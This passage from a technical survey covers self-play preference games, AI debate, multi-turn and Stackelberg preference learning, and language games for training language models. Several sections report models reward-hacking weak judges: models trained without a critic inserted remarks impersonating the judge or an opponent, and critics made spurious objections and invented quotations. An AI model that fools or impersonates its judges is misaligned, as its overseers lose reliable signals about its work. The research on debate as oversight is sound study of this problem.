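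Doing the same for SPPO would take little compute. The starting model and nine checkpoints make 45 pairs, so one answer from each model to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would require about 36,000 PairRM comparisons, while a single round of SPPO training uses about 200,000. Repeating the comparisons with an independent judge would test whether the oracle is flawed, and tracking the log-probabilities of preferred answers on held-out prompts would help reveal optimization error. Looking for cycles on individual prompts would take many more comparisons.

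## Models trained against each other in dialogue and debate

In debate, models respond to each other's arguments, whereas in a preference game each model only gives one answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a model take turns making short statements, a human judge picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information, and self-play trains both to win. OpenAI illustrated the idea with a question about the best place to go on vacation. If one model says Alaska, a person can't easily tell whether that is right, but a second model can dispute it, and the argument can narrow to a claim simple enough to check.

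### How debate differs from a preference game

The judge replaces the preference oracle, and one side's gain is usually still the other's loss. In some experiments each side defends an answer that the experimenters assign, while in others a proposer solves a problem and a critic attacks the solution.

| | Preference game | Assigned answers | Proposer and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side produces | One response | Speeches for a given answer | A solution, or a critique of it |
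| Order | Neither sees the other's response | Opening speeches, then replies | The critic sees the solution |
| Roles | Interchangeable | Interchangeable if sides are random | Different |
| Aim | Responses the oracle prefers | A correct verdict | A correct solution |

Training one model against itself, as Swamy and colleagues do, relies on the game being symmetric. A debate in which one side has the easier case isn't symmetric, but assigning the sides at random makes it so. Let V(π, π') be the probability that the first side wins when π argues for it and π' argues for the second. After a coin toss for sides, π beats π' with probability

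½ V(π, π') + ½ [1 − V(π', π)]

Exchanging π and π' turns this into one minus itself. The game therefore has a value of one half again, and one network can learn both sides if its prompt says which side it is on. The network then has to be good at both, because its exploitability is

½ [max over π' of V(π', π) − min over π' of V(π, π')]

Suppose a newly trained proposer would win 75% of debates against the model's critic, and a newly trained critic would limit the model's proposer to a 60% win rate. The exploitability is half the difference between these rates, or 0.075. The model's win rate against itself, averaged over both sides, is 50% however badly it plays.

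Using one network for both the proposer and the critic saves memory, but training the critic also changes the proposer. Separate networks avoid this interference. They need not converge as slowly as uncoupled learners, because the training program still records both sides' moves.

Longer games also complicate the updates. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its turns, so the chance of winning is no longer linear in the turns' probabilities. An algorithm that updates each turn separately has to estimate how that turn affects the final verdict.

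### Honesty at equilibrium depends on the judge

Debate is supposed to produce true answers, but truth affects the payoffs only through the judge's verdicts. Suppose a model can argue honestly or use a misleading trick, and an honest argument beats the trick with probability q. The Nash policy is always honest if q is 0.51 and always misleading if q is 0.49, and a convergence theorem applies in both cases.

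A KL penalty makes the change less abrupt, because the equilibrium policy's odds of being honest are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((q − 1/2)/τ). With q = 0.4 and a reference policy that is honest 90% of the time, the equilibrium policy is honest 77% of the time at τ = 0.1, but 0.04% at τ = 0.01.

Debaters can still use tricks at equilibrium even if honest arguments beat most tricks. Suppose a trick beats a plain honest argument, a speech exposing the trick beats the trick, and the plain argument beats the exposing speech when there is no trick to expose. If all three margins are equal, debaters at equilibrium use the trick a third of the time.

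Irving and colleagues show that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. A judge working alone could check answers only to problems in NP, a class that most researchers believe is much smaller. The result assumes that the judge correctly decides the simple claim at the end of the debate, and training may not reach optimal play.

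Persuading a real judge of the truth can be hard. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used known answers to mathematics problems to reward a critic in two ways. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for leading a weaker judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

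In their debates, the critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. A critic prompted to confirm correct solutions often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, and it ended up making the same petty objections as a critic prompted to attack.

### Conversations with several turns

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) extended the regularized game to whole conversations. Its algorithm, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), trains a model that talks to a fixed partner, such as a simulated student. The model holds two separate conversations from the same starting point, and the oracle compares them when both have ended. The game stays symmetric because the opponent is the other conversation rather than the partner, but the theory therefore doesn't cover two learning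 models that argue with each other.

To evaluate a single turn, MTPO uses a quantity Q_t(x, y). This is the probability that a conversation continuing from state x with response y will beat a complete conversation by the current policy, minus the expected KL penalties from that turn on. Every turn then gets its own mirror descent update:

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1−ητ) μ(y | x)^(ητ) exp(η Q_t(x, y))

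With shrinking steps, the last iterate provably converges to the regularized equilibrium:

KL(π*, π_t) ≤ 32HB²/(τ²(t+1)), where B ≤ max(4τH log(1/μ_min), 1)

H is the number of turns, B bounds the size of Q_t, and μ_min is the smallest nonzero probability the reference policy assigns to any response. Rare responses matter because Q_t includes the penalties for later turns, which can be large if the policy comes to favour such a response.

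When the logarithmic term is larger, τ cancels and the bound becomes 512H³ log²(1/μ_min)/(t+1). For ten turns, if the least likely response has probability e^(−100), guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 51 billion exact updates.

The argument that removed the dependence on rare responses for a single turn also works here, but it gives a worse bound when there are many turns. If training starts from μ, the values of Q_t for different responses can differ by at most 1 at the last turn, which limits the penalty there. The limit doubles with each earlier turn. With τ = 0.1 and the same rarest response, this lowers the bound from 120 to 4 for three turns but raises it from 400 to 512 for ten.

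Shani and colleagues tested MTPO on simulated lessons, in which a teacher model explained a topic to a student model with its own learning preferences. MTPO's lessons beat those of a multi-turn version of RLHF in 56.7% of comparisons. A variant that uses Nash-MD's mixture as the opponent won 58.8%. When the larger model Gemini Ultra judged the lessons, the variant beat multi-turn RLHF 71% of the time with a 770-million-parameter teacher and 86% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

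The game-theoretic approach did worse when the oracle compared individual turns instead of whole conversations. Nash-MD then won only 37% or 43% of comparisons with RLHF, depending on how the oracle judged a turn. Shani and colleagues suggest that these judgments were inaccurate and that Nash-MD, by optimizing for them, moved further from the reference policy than RLHF did.

### Answering after seeing the other response

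Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, make the two players move in turn. A leader answers the prompt, and a follower sees that answer and tries to produce one that people prefer. The name comes from Stackelberg's economic model of a firm that commits before its rival. Without penalties, the leader's best answer is the y that achieves

max over y, min over y' of P(y ≻ y')

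The leader gains nothing by randomizing, since the follower sees the answer before replying. But the leader's policy lacks the Nash policy's guarantee of winning at least half the time. In the earlier game with three types of annotator and ε = 0.1, y1's lowest win probability is 0.383, while the lowest for each of the other answers is 0.308. The leader therefore always answers y1, as the reward maximizer does, and the follower exploits this by answering y2. If there is a Condorcet winner, the leader and the Nash policy both choose it.

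The penalized game has a simpler form than the Nash game. For each answer y, the follower's best reply can be solved exactly, and substituting it into the leader's objective gives the answer a fixed score:

s(y) = −τ_F log Σ ω_ref(y' | y) exp(−P(y ≻ y')/τ_F)

Here ω_ref is the follower's reference policy and τ_F is the strength of its penalty. The leader then solves an ordinary RLHF problem with this score, even when preferences form a cycle. If τ_F is very small, the score is the answer's worst win probability. If τ_F is very large, it is the average win probability against the follower's reference policy, which is a Borda score when that policy ignores y.

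In practice, the algorithm trains both players at once, so the leader's score changes as the follower learns. The guarantee from Pásztor and colleagues covers only the average over training, not the last iterate.

They see the follower as a way to help individual users. In a cycle of three answers with equal majorities, a user who wants one of the answers has a 70% chance of seeing it in three independent samples from the Nash policy. A follower that repeatedly responds to the previous answer produces all three. Sampling from the Nash policy without repeats would do just as well in this example, although preventing repeats is harder when a model can phrase the same answer in many ways.

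On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the leader won 50.3% of comparisons with Nash-MD-PG. The follower's revisions beat the leader's drafts 60.5% of the time and Nash-MD-PG's answers 59.4% of the time, although the follower had not seen Nash-MD-PG's answers. Drafting and then revising is itself a policy, so Nash-MD-PG's exploitability under the evaluating preference model was at least 0.094.

A larger run started from an 8B Llama model with a length-controlled win rate of 8.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and after training the leader reached 35.0% and the follower 44.6%. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, training raised the leader's accuracy from 67.5% to 71.7% and the follower's from 59.9% to 61.9%. The follower may have started lower because its prompt is longer.

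### Debaters trained by self-play

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the first successful training experiment, which used questions about short stories. Two copies of an 8B Llama model read the story and defended different answers, one correct and one plausible but wrong. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

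At each of its turns, the model wrote two speeches. The debate continued from each one, and the judge's final confidence was the reward for a variant of DPO. After two rounds of training, the model's win rate against the other checkpoints had risen from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 new questions had risen by 4 percentage points. Models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent became more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

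Replying to the other side seems to have added little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over checkpoints, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading cases for both answers by models that never saw each other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side worked as well as debates with two. The gain may have come mostly from better evidence, since the trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story.

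Kenton and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the judge has all the information but is less capable than the model it supervises. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both solved mathematics problems and played the critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times. The proposer's reward was the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining fraction. For comparison, they also trained the model with the same judge but no critic, and with rewards based on the correct answers.

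Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or an opponent, and accuracy later fell even as the reward rose. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with correct answers as the reward. With the critic, it held steady after about 40% of training. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

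The debate was stable only with restrictions. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this, though it also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, debate training probably teaches models to exploit the judge by default. They cite another 2026 experiment in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

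One of their preliminary tests was in effect a preference game, in which the judge compared two solutions by the same model and rewarded the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored solutions separately, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Debate did better at keeping the solutions correct, even though the theorems about preference games apply less directly to debate than to this test.

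It is unclear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues say it does, because preliminary runs with fixed critics did no better than runs with no critic. The research group Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from optimizing the critic in a simulation of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and the group selected the solutions and critiques that worked best with the judge. The critic responded to a known solution, like the follower in a Stackelberg game.

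On coding and formal proof problems, selecting solutions without a critic lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Choosing stronger critiques had no measurable further benefit. The simulation's main tests used only 28 questions, and it could not produce tricks absent from the samples. A model can learn such tricks during long training, so a critic that adapts may matter more there.

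A critic also has to know something that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on coding and logic puzzles, without training them. The critic could agree with the solution, and both sides could win, so the game was not constant-sum. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three pairs, mainly because the judge rejected more wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of checking them.

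As in the story debates, rebuttals made no measurable difference. But in Kenton and colleagues' training runs, when the judge was even weaker, unable to reason privately and limited to fewer than 50 words, the proposer's rebuttal slowed the loss of accuracy. It did so even though the critic often invented quotations and the proposer answered in capital letters.

### Language games with fixed rules

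Some games need no judge because their rules let a program determine the winner by checking the text. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses one such game, Adversarial Taboo. An attacker who knows a secret word tries to get a defender to say it unwittingly, while the defender tries to guess it.

Cheng and colleagues trained one model to play both roles, aiming to improve its reasoning rather than to find the game's equilibrium. The model first learned to follow the rules by imitating GPT-4's games, then went through three rounds of reinforcement learning on its own games, with a KL penalty to limit each update. They report that its scores on reasoning benchmarks improved with each round.

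In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, three-card Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, while imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%. The gains from self-play were smaller for models that had already had more training: 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a model already trained to reason.

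Training collapsed without a correction that subtracts from each reward the average reward for that role in that game, so that a player gets no credit for having the easier side. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its benchmark average fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the average rose to 47%.

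Subtracting such an average reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. A theorem about exact updates would therefore apply equally to both versions, so the collapse was a failure of optimization rather than a property of the game.

Training against an opponent that made random moves also collapsed, while training against a fixed Gemini model helped at first and then plateaued. The win rate against that Gemini model rose from 0% to 62.5%, but reasoning improved less than with self-play.

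### Win rates, judge accuracy and exploitability

None of these debate or game experiments reports exploitability. Arnesen and colleagues report win rates and the judge's accuracy, and they compute the overall win rates from Elo scores. Elo gives each checkpoint one number, as a Bradley-Terry model does, so it would hide a cycle among checkpoints.

In SPIRAL, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that self-play keeps providing a suitable challenge. But a model that had stopped learning would also win about 50% of games, and one that was cycling slowly through strategies could win slightly more.

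Kenton and colleagues came closest to a direct test by pairing proposers and critics from different stages of training. Against fixed opponents, the critic improved for about the first 25% of training and the proposer for about the first 40%. Later changes were inconsistent and showed no clear cycling. But they only compared checkpoints 5% of training apart, which could miss a slow cycle, and none of the opponents had trained specifically against a frozen model.

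In debate, such a test would require training a new critic and a new proposer, each against the frozen model. In Kuhn poker, exploitability can be calculated exactly because a hand has only 12 distinct decision points. Researchers could estimate the model's choices at each point by repeated sampling, then use a short program to compute the best reply.
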